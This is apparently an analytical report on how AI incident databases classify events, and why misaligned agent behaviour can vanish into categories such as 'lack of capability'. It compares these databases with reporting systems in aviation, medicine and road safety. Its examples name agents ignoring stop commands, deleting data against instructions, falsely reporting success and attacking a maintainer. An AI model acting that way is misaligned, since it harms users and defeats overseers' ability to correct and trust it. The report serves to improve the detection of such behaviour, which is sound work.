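Atherton used narrower groups for the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026. One of them, "Agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse", has 11 incidents. These include one in which OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails despite commands to stop, but also others involving phishing sites that criminals allegedly made with Gemini, and a ransomware operator. The group is useful to people interested in AI and computer security, but its total could rise either because agents disobeyed their users or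 because criminals used agents that followed their instructions. Atherton presents the groups as editorial, not as measures of frequency.

### Many events, one record

A database can also obscure misaligned behaviour by combining events before anyone classifies them. The OECD monitor, for example, has a single record for the Observatory's 306 incidents for July 2026. The record's summary mentions systems that lied and ignored instructions, but the record adds only one to any count. Its harm types, "public interest" and "psychological", don't indicate deleted files or ignored instructions.

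The monitor was adding about 1,000 records a month that autumn, so 306 separate records would have been nearly a third of a month's growth. Many of the 306 would probably not have met the OECD's definition of an incident, and few had press coverage of their own. The monitor also groups articles by story, and this was one story. Still, someone using the monitor to check whether agents were becoming less obedient would see almost nothing of the rise the Observatory recorded.

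AIID's rule on *variants* could have a similar effect. A variant has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, and AIID lists it under the first reported incident without giving it its own number. This keeps the database from filling up with near-duplicates, but a sign of misalignment is often a rise in one kind of behaviour. If a popular coding agent kept deleting protected files, the repeats could all count as variants, and the number of incidents would stay the same.

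AIID's editors don't always combine similar events. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7690* (2026) shows that they split Anthropic's July disclosure into three incidents, one for each organisation that Claude had entered. Anthropic had counted six test runs. A chart of "incidents" could therefore show one, three or six for the same disclosure, depending on whether its maker counted disclosures, organisations or test runs.

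### 7.3 as a residual category

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how people use classifications in practice, including the International Classification of Diseases. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), they described an ideal system that sorts by consistent principles, has categories that do not overlap, and covers everything. None of the working systems they examined met all these conditions. Real systems often put items that fit nowhere else into residual categories, such as "not elsewhere classified".

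The MIT taxonomy mixes several classification principles and its categories overlap, but none is called "other". Incidents that fit nowhere else still need a label, and most of them can go under 7.3, because almost any unwanted result can count as a failure to perform reliably. A biased hiring tool can go under discrimination, and a deepfake scam under malicious actors. If an agent deletes a database and no malicious actor is involved, 7.3 is the easiest remaining category to choose.

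A residual category is less misleading if readers can recognise it as one. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* had three language models classify 6,639 incidents using 20 entries, most of them about the security of language models. The models could also choose "out of scope", which the study treats as a correct answer rather than a failure to classify. Readers can tell from a large "out of scope" total that the categories left something out, but they could easily take a large "lack of capability" total to mean that somebody had diagnosed incompetence.

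The study also recorded where the three models disagreed for each pair of entries. The same method would suit the boundary between 7.1 and 7.3. If several models often disagreed between the two, a person could review those incidents first, even if the majority chose 7.3 every time.

Allowing more than one label per incident would also help, and the taxonomy doesn't prevent it. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, uses MIT's domains as tags and gives each incident one or more. Replit's agent could then be in both 7.1 and 7.3. But a coder would still have to be willing to say that the agent was pursuing its own goals to use 7.1. If the evidence seemed too weak for that, the incident would probably be labeled only 7.3.

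### Perhaps most of these failures really are incapacity

A simpler explanation for the size of 7.3 is that most AI failures are due to incapacity. AIID goes back many years, and until recently few of the systems in it could have pursued a goal against anyone's wishes. Its summer 2026 batch still includes a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter because it failed to detect the glass, and software that skipped students' names at a graduation ceremony. Incapacity is enough to explain both. AIID's entry criteria also exclude most of the misbehaviour that developers catch in testing, so even a coder who made no mistakes might find very few incidents for 7.1.

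This is probably right about most of the 253 incidents, and may even be right about Replit. But we can't confirm it from the total, which would be the same if the software routinely put incidents of agents disobeying instructions in 7.3.

Someone could check by rereading the 253 incidents and noting whether the system broke an explicit instruction, ignored a stop command or reported work it hadn't done. Experts needed three to five minutes per incident for existing GMF labels, and at that rate one person would take between 13 and 21 hours. The tracker's stored justifications would speed this up, and its June export has a "behaviour type" column, which Giudici and colleagues did not need to compare the severity of different harms. If only two or three of the incidents involved broken instructions, the incapacity explanation would be well supported for the period they cover. If thirty did,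 many of them from the past two years, "lack of capability" would have obscured a sign of misalignment.

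## What have aviation, medicine, road safety and software security learned about classifying incidents?

Anyone who reread the 253 "lack of capability" incidents would have to rely on the written account of each one. Older reporting systems also rely on written accounts, and the people who run them have had decades to learn what categories add to those accounts and what they hide.

### Aviation: near misses with the story attached

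In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but it shared the information only within the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds the system, but NASA runs it and removes reporters' names, so pilots can admit mistakes without the regulator learning who they are. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days also get limited protection from penalties. In 2023 pilots, controllers, mechanics and others submitted 106,087 reports.

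ASRS's entry test is almost the reverse of AIID's. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, ASRS does not process accident reports, which go to the National Transportation Safety Board, so its analysts don't have to divide their attention between near misses and crashes. AIID would usually exclude the case in which a built-in safeguard stops the accounting agent from deleting the folder, but an AI database with a rule like ASRS's would accept it.

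Two analysts screen each report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within five working days, and ASRS combines reports of the same event. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the public database, but NASA keeps a record of every report's broad category, so the unpublished ones can still be counted.

NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) has separate lists for anomalies, such as straying from an assigned altitude, for who or what detected the problem, for what happened as a result, and for the human and other factors that contributed. A single flight can involve several anomalies. *NASP-T* (2025) describes a research dataset of ASRS reports, each with one or more problem categories.

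The analyst also picks one "primary problem" from 18 options. This loses less information than the single subdomain in MIT's tracker, because the record also keeps the other codes and the narrative. An analyst who can't tell what the main problem was can choose "Ambiguous", which is one of the 18 options.

The list of results includes "Automation Overrode Flight Crew" and an entry for crews that overrode the automation. Both are effectively behaviour tags. An analyst can tick the first without knowing whether the system correctly prevented a stall or wrongly pushed the nose down.

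The FAA warns that ASRS data should not generally be used to establish distributions or trends, because some groups report more readily than others and many people have never heard of the system. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. That drop does not show that flying became 39% safer. The FAA still considers the reports very effective for finding hazards that deserve further analysis. A misalignment signal is also meant only to find such hazards, but it is a trend, so the FAA's warning applies to it.

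AI has no equivalent of the ASRS reporter. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude usually finds out quickly, has a reason to report it, and can explain the mistake if an analyst calls. The accounting firm learned of its missing folder after two days and would gain nothing by reporting the loss to a database. The agent's explanation might be unreliable.

NASA also destroys the original reports after processing, to protect the people who sent them. This probably loses little information, because the narrative NASA keeps contains most of what the reporter knew. If an AI database did the same with an agent's logs, it would destroy the best evidence of whether the agent forgot its instruction or overrode it.

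### Which account does the coder read?

One event can produce several written accounts, and the choice between them can matter more than the choice of coder. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,792 repairs of cockpit displays made by GE Aerospace. Each repair had three descriptions. In an invented example, the customer writes that the display goes blank intermittently, the technician writes that the fault is in the processor assembly, and the final record lists that assembly as replaced.

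The researchers trained models to predict which parts the workshop had replaced, using one description at a time. Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The scores for the customer's and technician's reports differed by 0.46, much more than the scores for different types of model. The technician had examined the display, so no model could have extracted the same information from the customer's complaint.

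A news story about a disobedient agent resembles the customer's complaint, while the agent's logs are closer to the technician's report. Obtaining logs may therefore improve a database's cause labels more than upgrading the language model used to classify news stories.

ASRS analysts write a short synopsis of each report. The median synopsis is 19 tokens (roughly, words) long, compared with 178 for the reporter's narrative. Some of the models that Ihshaish and colleagues trained predicted the primary problem better from the synopsis than from the narrative. But the analyst who writes the synopsis also assigns the primary problem, so the synopsis may reflect a decision the analyst has already made. The same could happen in the 2025 version of the MIT tracker, in which a language model summarised the reports and chose the subdomain in one step. If a second model read only those summaries and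 chose the same subdomains, the agreement would be weak evidence that the subdomains were right.

### Can coders agree on human error?

Investigators in aviation and several other industries use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to classify incidents by cause. Its 19 categories are grouped into four tiers: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, poor supervision, and the influence of the wider organisation.

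Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 safety professionals with similar training classify 95 statements of cause drawn from real incident and accident reports. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.79 on the tier and 0.67 on the category. It varied a lot among the five kinds of unsafe act:

| Category | Meaning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
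| Routine violation | Habitually breaking a rule | 0.76 |
| Perceptual error | Misreading or misperceiving something | 0.72 |
| Exceptional violation | An unusual, isolated breach of a rule | 0.63 |
| Skill-based error | A slip in something done without conscious thought | 0.56 |
| Decision error | A conscious choice that turned out to be wrong | 0.46 |

Coders often recognised an unsafe act but disagreed about whether it was a slip or a bad decision. To tell these apart, they had to judge how much conscious thought had gone into the act. Deciding whether an AI agent forgot an instruction or overrode it requires a similar judgement. Coders agreed more often that somebody had broken a rule, which is encouraging for a tag such as "acted against an explicit instruction". However, agreement on violations by supervisors was only 0.53.

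The task was also easier than real coding, because the coders received each cause as a statement and didn't have to find it in a long report. Even so, some classified the consequence instead of the cause. For example, a statement about a construction worker smoking marijuana on the job was meant to be coded as an exceptional violation, but some coders chose a category for the worker's mental or physical state.

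Studies disagree on whether HFACS is reliable. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) concluded that it is. But *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* found low agreement on how to categorize military air traffic control incidents, both among controllers and among human factors specialists.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The US Department of Defense added 147 detailed codes to its version of HFACS. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 military officers used this version to classify an interview about a dangerous incident. Overall agreement was a respectable 0.75. But on average, only 22.5% of the detailed codes selected as causes were chosen by at least half the officers.

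The two figures are compatible because most codes obviously don't apply to any one incident. Suppose two coders each choose five of the 147 codes and have none in common. They still agree that the other 137 don't apply, which is 93% raw agreement, even though they disagree completely about the cause. Correcting for chance should reduce this effect. But Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, quoted earlier research attributing the good overall scores to codes that "clearly did not apply". According to Burnham, the Air Force stopped using the scheme for two classes of ground mishap in October 2015 because it was unreliable.

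Scott Shappell, who helped develop HFACS, replied that the department had added the 147 codes itself and would have been wiser to cut them than to discard the framework. That seems a fair defence of HFACS and a good argument for keeping a list of behaviour tags short.

The same effect could make an AI database look more reliable than it is. If almost no incident gets a "misalignment" label, coders will agree about nearly all incidents, even if they disagree about the few where the label might apply. A database should therefore publish agreement for each rare label, counting only the incidents to which at least one coder applied it.

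Coders would probably agree even less often on the internal causes of an AI system's failures than they do on human error in HFACS. Everyone who codes human error has forgotten things and cut corners, and investigators can often interview the person involved. Coders have no comparable experience to help them judge why a language model fails to follow an instruction.

### Patient safety: what happened, why, and what it led to

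In 2009 the World Health Organization published *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety*, a framework for describing incidents in which patients were or could have been harmed. WHO calls it an information model and says it "is not a classification". Hospitals and countries already had their own reporting systems, and WHO wanted to let people combine and learn from reports that used different terms. More than 250 experts took part in a survey to refine the framework.

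The framework has ten classes of information. *Examining markers of safety in homecare* arranges most of them in three groups. The first contains the type of incident and the outcome for the patient. The second gives the context, including contributing factors. The third covers how someone detected the problem, what limited the damage, and what people did afterwards.

Because these classes are separate, an incident keeps its type whether or not anyone was hurt. *Patient misidentification and data integrity risks in ultrasound imaging*, a 2026 case report, describes an incident in which identity mix-ups left some scans unverified or hard to find. The available documents showed no confirmed harm to a patient. The incident still counts as a problem of documentation, communication and patient identification, with staff and workload among the contributing factors.

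For the accounting agent, the type could be "deleted data against an instruction". If a safeguard blocked the deletion, a coder would change the type to an attempt, record the outcome as "none", and add the safeguard as a mitigating factor. A researcher could then count successful and blocked attempts together, and would no longer mistake an improvement in safeguards for an improvement in the agents.

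Separate classes also let a database put its effort where the judgement is hardest. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, a study of hospital investigations, used the WHO framework to identify each incident's main type. One researcher did this under expert direction because it needed less interpretation than the later steps. Five researchers worked on those steps, which included identifying the contributing factors.

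Medicine has had more trouble with incidents that involve software. In *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, Jabin (2026) gives the example of a doctor who enters a prescription into a computer system that allows the same order twice, and someone notices the duplicate before it harms the patient. Depending on the scheme, this could be classified as a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem, so a hospital that searched only under "software design" might never find it.

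Jabin argues that better categories can't fully solve this, because classification always breaks an interaction into separate pieces. Adding categories changes what information is lost but doesn't prevent the loss. Classifying incidents also tends to put the blame on "use error" by whoever was at the keyboard, and to make a fault that spreads through many hospitals look like a series of isolated events.

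Both habits have parallels in AI databases. The OECD's monitor attributed the Replit deletion partly to "misuse". A single model can also make the same mistake for thousands of customers, and no single record will show that.

Jabin is probably right that no scheme can capture everything, but this doesn't make all schemes equally bad. The duplicate prescription becomes hard to find mainly if a coder has to choose one of the four labels. If the record included all four labels and a narrative, a researcher could at least find the case and reconstruct the interaction.

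Patient safety has a simpler task in one respect, because the WHO framework is about harm to patients and a hospital normally knows who its patients are. When an AI system spreads false information or discriminates against job applicants, the people harmed may never find out.

### Medicines: scattered symptoms and common illnesses

Drug regulators face a similar problem when doctors report side effects. For three patients with the same condition, one doctor may report a diagnosis, another a symptom and a third an abnormal blood test. To make such reports searchable, regulators and companies code them in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It is a controlled vocabulary with five levels, from very specific terms up to broad groups, most of which are based on parts of the body.

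A MedDRA term can belong to more than one of these groups. Influenza, for instance, is both an infection and a respiratory disorder, so a researcher can find it under either. One group is marked as primary, and summaries that use only primary groups count each term once, so their totals add up as they would with single labels. An AI incident database could likewise list a deletion as both a loss of data and a breach of instructions, with one marked as primary.

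Even this isn't enough when signs of one condition are spread across many groups. A severe allergic reaction may appear in one report as "anaphylactic shock" and in another as a rash with wheezing. *Standardised MedDRA Queries* are ready-made searches that gather the terms for one condition. Many have a narrow version, limited to terms that very probably indicate the condition, and a broad version that catches more cases but also more false alarms.

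Some queries also use combinations. The one for anaphylaxis accepts reports with a clear diagnosis, as well as reports that combine symptoms that would mean little alone, such as a skin symptom and a breathing symptom.

A similar query for misalignment could have a narrow version that finds incidents tagged "acted against an explicit instruction" or "continued after a stop command". A broad version could add incidents tagged with both deleted data and a false report of success. Coders wouldn't have to decide whether an incident was caused by misalignment, and researchers could change the query later and rerun it on old records. But if no coder had tagged that a system disobeyed an instruction, researchers would have to search the text of the reports for it.

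Some harms are so unusual that people notice them without a system for classifying incidents. From the late 1950s, pregnant women in many countries took thalidomide, a sedative, for nausea. Thousands of their babies were born with severely shortened or missing limbs. Such injuries were otherwise so rare that a few cases could alarm a doctor, and in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked them to the drug.

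The harm from the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was much harder to detect. The drug increased the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among older people. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack while taking it had little reason to suspect the drug, and it was hard to tell from individual reports how many of the heart attacks would have happened without it. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that patients taking it had heart attacks and strokes about twice as often as those taking a placebo.

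The attack that an agent published on a Matplotlib maintainer was more like the birth defects caused by thalidomide. People recognised it as strange at once, and it would probably have become known under any classification. Deleted files are more like heart attacks, since software and people have always deleted files by accident. If misaligned agents made such deletions twice as common, each one could still look like an ordinary mistake, and only a separate count of cases where an agent disobeyed instructions would be likely to reveal the increase.

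AI developers can partly imitate a drug trial by giving an old model and a new one the same tasks. But once a system is in general use, it has no control group, and customers may start giving a more capable agent riskier work. A company can also change the model behind a product overnight and keep the name, whereas a drug remains the same substance while it is on sale.

### Road safety: one defect under many codes

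Starting in February 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund for the defect had approved claims for 114 deaths.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had been receiving reports of the problem since 2003. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined why the agency had missed it. Manufacturers had to sort their early-warning data into 24 broad codes, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A faulty air bag part inside a seat could go under air bags, seats or electrical system.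 When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA let them decide.

The ignition-switch reports ended up in very different places:

| Date | What the account described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other", and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | A Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
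| February 2007 | A GM service bulletin warned that drivers could turn the key by accident and lose electrical systems | Steering |
| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice's ignition turned off several times when a GM employee's knee hit items on the key ring | Electrical |

Anyone counting by code would have seen four unrelated problems, but three of the four accounts mention a knee. In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash searched the regulator's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions turning off while the car was moving. Three of them mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably slipped and prevented the air bags from deploying. GM then reported this crash to the regulator as involving none of the systems on the list.

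The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, argued that the limited codes "were simply not sufficient" to identify the defect. The inspector general's evidence supports the weaker conclusion that inconsistent coding was one cause among several. The regulator received the trooper's report in June 2007, but neither of the two employees who reviewed it noted the link between the switch and the air bags. Staff assigned to air bags had no training in them. One person screened about 330 complaints a day and set aside roughly 90%. Later, the regulator's software skipped a batch of GM's reports because it couldn't read .docx files.

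A longer list of codes would not have been enough either. The consumer complaint system already had a code for ignition switches, but contractors filed the 2003 complaint under the headlight switch. The regulator's screener said that 50% to 75% of consumers picked the wrong part on the form.

Staff did notice a pattern in the harm. In September 2007 one of them proposed investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal two months later. It believed the drivers hadn't worn seatbelts and the cars had left the road before crashing, and an investigator had found the complaint rate similar to that of comparable cars.

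Officials also disagreed about whether they needed to know a problem's cause before acting. The head of the screening division expected proposals to identify one, but the chiefs of the investigative divisions thought a pattern of safety concerns was more important. According to the agency's lawyers, the agency could force a recall by showing that a problem was severe and either frequent or traceable to a root cause. The lawyers' standard would suit AI databases better than the screening chief's, because a rise in agents breaking instructions can justify an investigation long before anyone knows why it happened.

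The regulator's staff also told the Office of Inspector General that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". An AI company that has to report its own incidents could use "unexpected behaviour" in the same way. A yes-or-no question about whether the system broke an explicit instruction would make this kind of evasion harder.

Cars are easier to monitor than AI agents in two ways. An ignition switch is a standard part, so once engineers found the defect in one car, they could look for it in every model that used the same switch. The regulator also knows how many vehicles a company has built, so it can calculate the rate of complaints per vehicle. An AI agent may obey an instruction on one run and break it on the next, and outsiders seldom know how many people use it.

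### Software security: an identifier that outlasts the category

Software security has largely avoided making its records depend on their categories. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has given publicly known security flaws their own identifiers. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711, which contains a year and a number but not the type of flaw. Companies and researchers can therefore be sure they are discussing the same flaw even if they classify it differently.

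A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes types of flaw, such as failing to check whether data fits into the memory reserved for it. Analysts link each CVE record to one or more of these types. The record keeps its identifier even if analysts later correct the link or CWE's maintainers add a new type. AIID's incident numbers already work this way, which is why MIT could reclassify AIID's records. A company's private log of misbehaving agents would need similar numbers before anyone could match its entries with public ones.

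CWE's maintainers also discourage analysts from using some of its entries. One is for exposing sensitive information to someone who shouldn't see it. Analysts often chose it because data had leaked, but a leak is a consequence that hundreds of weaknesses can produce. Another is the very broad entry for failing to check input properly, which analysts tended to choose when they had little information. MIT's "lack of capability or robustness" could carry a similar warning, so that coders would use it only after ruling out more specific labels.

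The US government's National Vulnerability Database has two placeholders for flaws it can't match to a type. One is for flaws with too little information to classify, and the other is for flaws that don't fit the types in use. The first group needs more evidence, while the second may need a new category. A single "other" label would hide this difference, and so does putting both kinds of AI incident under lack of capability.

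However, a CVE record describes a flaw, not an event. Criminals may exploit a flaw thousands of times or never, and it still gets only one identifier. An AI database that gave each kind of misbehaviour a single number would hide how often each kind occurred, as AIID's rule on variants can.

A flaw in ordinary code is also easier to identify precisely than one in an AI model. Researchers can usually reproduce it, and the record can list the versions it affects, so users know whether an update has fixed it. When a company updates an AI model on its own servers, outsiders may not learn that anything has changed. If a model that used to ignore instructions stops doing so, they can't be sure whether the company has fixed the problem or they haven't yet given the model the kind of task that triggers it.

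## How much does the choice change the chance of noticing a rise?

Suppose a database receives 1,000 incident reports in a year, and 40 of them describe misaligned behaviour. The next year, the number describing misaligned behaviour doubles to 80, while the number of other reports stays the same. We can use this example to compare how visible the same doubling would be under different schemes.

Counts vary from year to year by chance. If incidents happen independently, a count that averages N has a standard deviation of about the square root of N. A category that averages 100 incidents a year would often be off by 10 or so. Dividing a rise by the square root of the earlier count therefore measures the rise in standard deviations. A rise of 1 standard deviation could easily be chance, but a rise of more than 3 rarely is.

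| What the database counts | First year | Second year | Rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, in eight categories of equal size | 125 in each | 130 in each | 0.4 |
| Behaviour tag without errors | 40 | 80 | 6.3 |
| Tag that catches 60% of cases, with 2% false positives | 43.2 | 67.2 | 3.7 |
| Tag that catches 30% of cases, with 5% false positives | 60 | 72 | 1.5 |
| Single-label cause category that gets a quarter of the cases | 10 | 20 | 3.2 |
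| Single-label cause category that gets a twentieth of the cases | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |

Under the harm scheme, if the 40 extra incidents are spread evenly, each category gains only five, too few for anyone to notice. If all 40 were data losses, that category would go from 125 to 165, a rise of 3.6 standard deviations. But users of the database would see only that data losses had risen, and might blame ransomware or bad backups.

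The tags do much better or hardly better, depending on how accurately coders apply them. The carelessly applied tag in the fourth row does worse than a cause category that gets only a quarter of the cases, if coders put nothing else in that category. So accurate coding matters as much as the kind of scheme. A category that gets a twentieth of the cases is nearly useless, because one that averages two incidents a year would reach four or more by chance about one year in seven.

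The table somewhat overstates how noticeable the rise is under every scheme, because the first year's count is also subject to chance. A stricter test divides the rise by the square root of the two years' combined count. The perfect tag then scores 3.7, the 60% tag 2.3, the better cause category 1.8 and the careless tag 1.0. The order is the same, but only the perfect tag still shows the rise clearly. Real incidents also come in clusters, as when one faulty update affects dozens of customers, so ordinary variation is larger than the square root of the count.

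Lowering the threshold for concern would catch more real rises but also cause more false alarms. With 24 categories, as in MIT's taxonomy, at least one would rise by 2 standard deviations by chance alone in roughly two years out of five. Drug regulators face the same trade-off when they search reports of side effects. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that low thresholds produce more alarms than staff can investigate, while high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real side effects.

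### How coding errors shrink a rise

In the first year, the 60% tag finds 24 of the 40 misaligned incidents and wrongly includes about 19 of the other 960. Its total of 43 is close to the true 40, but nearly half of the incidents it counts are wrong. In the second year, the number of misaligned incidents doubles. The tag finds 48 of them and again wrongly includes about 19 others, so its total rises by only 56%. The careless tag starts with 12 real cases and 48 false ones, so its total rises by only 20% when the real number doubles.

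*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a coder catches, and *specificity* is the share of other cases that the coder correctly leaves out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula that connects them to the share a coder reports:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The second half of the formula, the false positives, makes up most of the total when the behaviour is rare, because the coder has so many other incidents to mislabel. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI models for drug discovery, uses the same relationship to show that, with coding errors, the measured difference between two shares is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That factor is 0.58 for the 60% tag and 0.25 for the careless one. The true share of misaligned incidents rises by 3.7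 percentage points, from 4% to 7.7%, but the measured rise with the careless tag is less than one point.

The same errors can make a count too high one year and too low the next. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that labelling errors overstate rare content and understate common content. With the 60% tag, the count is 43 incidents when the true number is 40, and 67 when it is 80.

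If the people running a database know their coder's error rates, they can run the formula backwards to recover the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating those rates from a *calibration set*, a sample whose correct labels are known. The correction would turn the 67 back into 80, but it would not make the rise easier to notice, because it enlarges the random variation as much as the rise. With the careless tag, the rise would still be about 1.5 standard deviations, and uncertainty about the error rates would lower that figure.

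A calibration set is also hard to build for rare behaviour, because a random sample contains too few cases to estimate sensitivity. Experts could check more of the suspicious incidents, but they would then have to weight the results to represent the whole database.

The correction fails when a coder finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that carry out transactions. In one set of cases the judge flagged nothing, so reweighting could not produce an estimate. A count near zero from such a judge therefore gives almost no information about the true rate. Neither does the handful of incidents under MIT's "AI pursuing its own goals", because nobody has yet measured how many of these the tracker's software misses.

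### Why agreement is not accuracy

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing the right answers, so databases usually report agreement between coders instead. The simplest measure, the percentage of incidents to which two coders give the same label, looks too good when a label is rare, as with the US military's 147 codes for human error. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

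*Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction for any number of coders.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* shows that kappa depends heavily on how common a label is, even when coders' error rates stay fixed. Suppose two coders each classify 95% of misaligned incidents and 95% of other incidents correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90% of incidents whatever the mix, but kappa will be 0.81 if half the incidents are misaligned and 0.40 if only 4% are. A rare label with a modest kappa can still help people notice a rise. In the worked example, a tag with these error rates would go from 86 to 124 incidents, a rise of 4.1 standard deviations.

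Sometimes, though, a low kappa reflects a real problem. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same answers with identical instructions. They agreed on a high percentage of answers for the label "Resource" because all three rejected it almost every time, but kappa was low because they disagreed about which answers were the exceptions. For two other labels, one model applied the label to nearly every answer while the others were stricter. If an incident database switched between models like these, its counts could jump without any change in the incidents.

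High agreement between coders can be just as misleading. The codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues used puts deleted files under lack of capability. Coders following such a codebook could agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) and still miss every case of misalignment (a sensitivity of 0).

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe this as a tension between *reliability* (different coders get the same result) and *validity* (the result captures the intended concept). Counting a keyword is perfectly reliable but often misses the concept. Coders who use more judgement can capture the concept better but disagree more.

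Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models label the same texts. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The models disagreed most about the texts the students disagreed about, and a clearer codebook increased agreement among the models and the students. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts and rules. But when a model and a person disagree, the comparison can't show whether the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or both readings are defensible.

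Human-level agreement is therefore a good reason to let a model do an expert's coding for an incident database, but it is not evidence that either can tell a misaligned agent from an incapable one. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting bounds that reflect disagreement between models, instead of assuming that every text has one right label. A simple version would give two yearly totals, one for incidents that every model tagged and one for incidents that at least one model tagged. If both totals rose sharply, the rise would not depend on how anyone settled the doubtful cases.

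An overall agreement figure can also hide a weakness in the part that matters most. Mengesha and colleagues tested software that searches databases for incidents of a given kind, such as injuries or damage involving driverless cars. The software's average kappa with human raters was 0.69 on whether an incident matched overall, higher than the 0.56 among the humans. Its average kappa was 0.51 on whether the harmful event had taken place, compared with 0.80 among the humans. Only three people rated this topic, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the test as a sanity check.

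### Comparing shares instead of counts

The number of reports about disobedient agents can rise simply because reports of every kind are rising. Drug regulators partly avoid this problem by using the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which compares a side effect's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about other drugs. An AI database can make the same comparison with a type of system in place of the drug and a behaviour tag in place of the side effect.

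In the second year of the worked example, suppose that 200 of the 1,040 incidents involve coding agents, and that all 80 misaligned incidents have the tag "ignored instruction":

| | Ignored instruction | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | a = 38 | b = 162 | 200 |
| All other systems | c = 42 | d = 798 | 840 |

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 19% ÷ 5% = 3.8

The share of incidents involving ignored instructions is thus 3.8 times as high with coding agents as without them. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan, uses the customary thresholds of a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how hard a difference is to explain by chance, and for coding agents it is about 45. They would easily meet all three thresholds,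 which would be a reason to read the 38 reports closely.

If twice as many people used coding agents and every kind of incident with them doubled, the table would show 76 ignored instructions out of 400. The count would double, but the ratio would stay at 3.8. For this reason, the European Medicines Agency considers changes in such ratios less sensitive to general publicity and wider use than changes in counts, though it notes that few studies have tested how well this works.

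The ratio fails in two situations that matter for misalignment. If a news story prompts people to report disobedience but no other fault, the ratio rises even though agents behave as before. If all AI systems become more disobedient together, both shares rise and the ratio may not change; for example, 38% divided by 10% is also 3.8. A database should therefore track the plain share of ignored instructions alongside the ratio.

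Splitting a tag too finely also weakens the ratio, because each part has fewer cases. The European Medicines Agency suggests treating two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single patient's case, without a specialist's evaluation, couldn't be expected to know which to use. By that standard, "forgot an instruction" and "overrode an instruction" are synonyms for most people who report AI incidents. Combining them when searching for a rise would lose little, and investigators with access to the logs could separate them afterwards.

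### How a flood of reports hides a signal

The PRR compares one type of system with everything else in the database, so it can change when everything else changes. Suppose another 1,000 reports arrive, all about deepfakes. None involves an ignored instruction, but 500 have the tag "false information". To keep the comparison simple, both tags start with the same numbers:

| Tag | Coding agents | Other systems before | PRR before | Other systems after | PRR after |
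|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instruction | 38 of 200 | 42 of 840 | 3.8 | 42 of 1,840 | 8.3 |
| False information | 38 of 200 | 42 of 840 | 3.8 | 542 of 1,840 | 0.6 |

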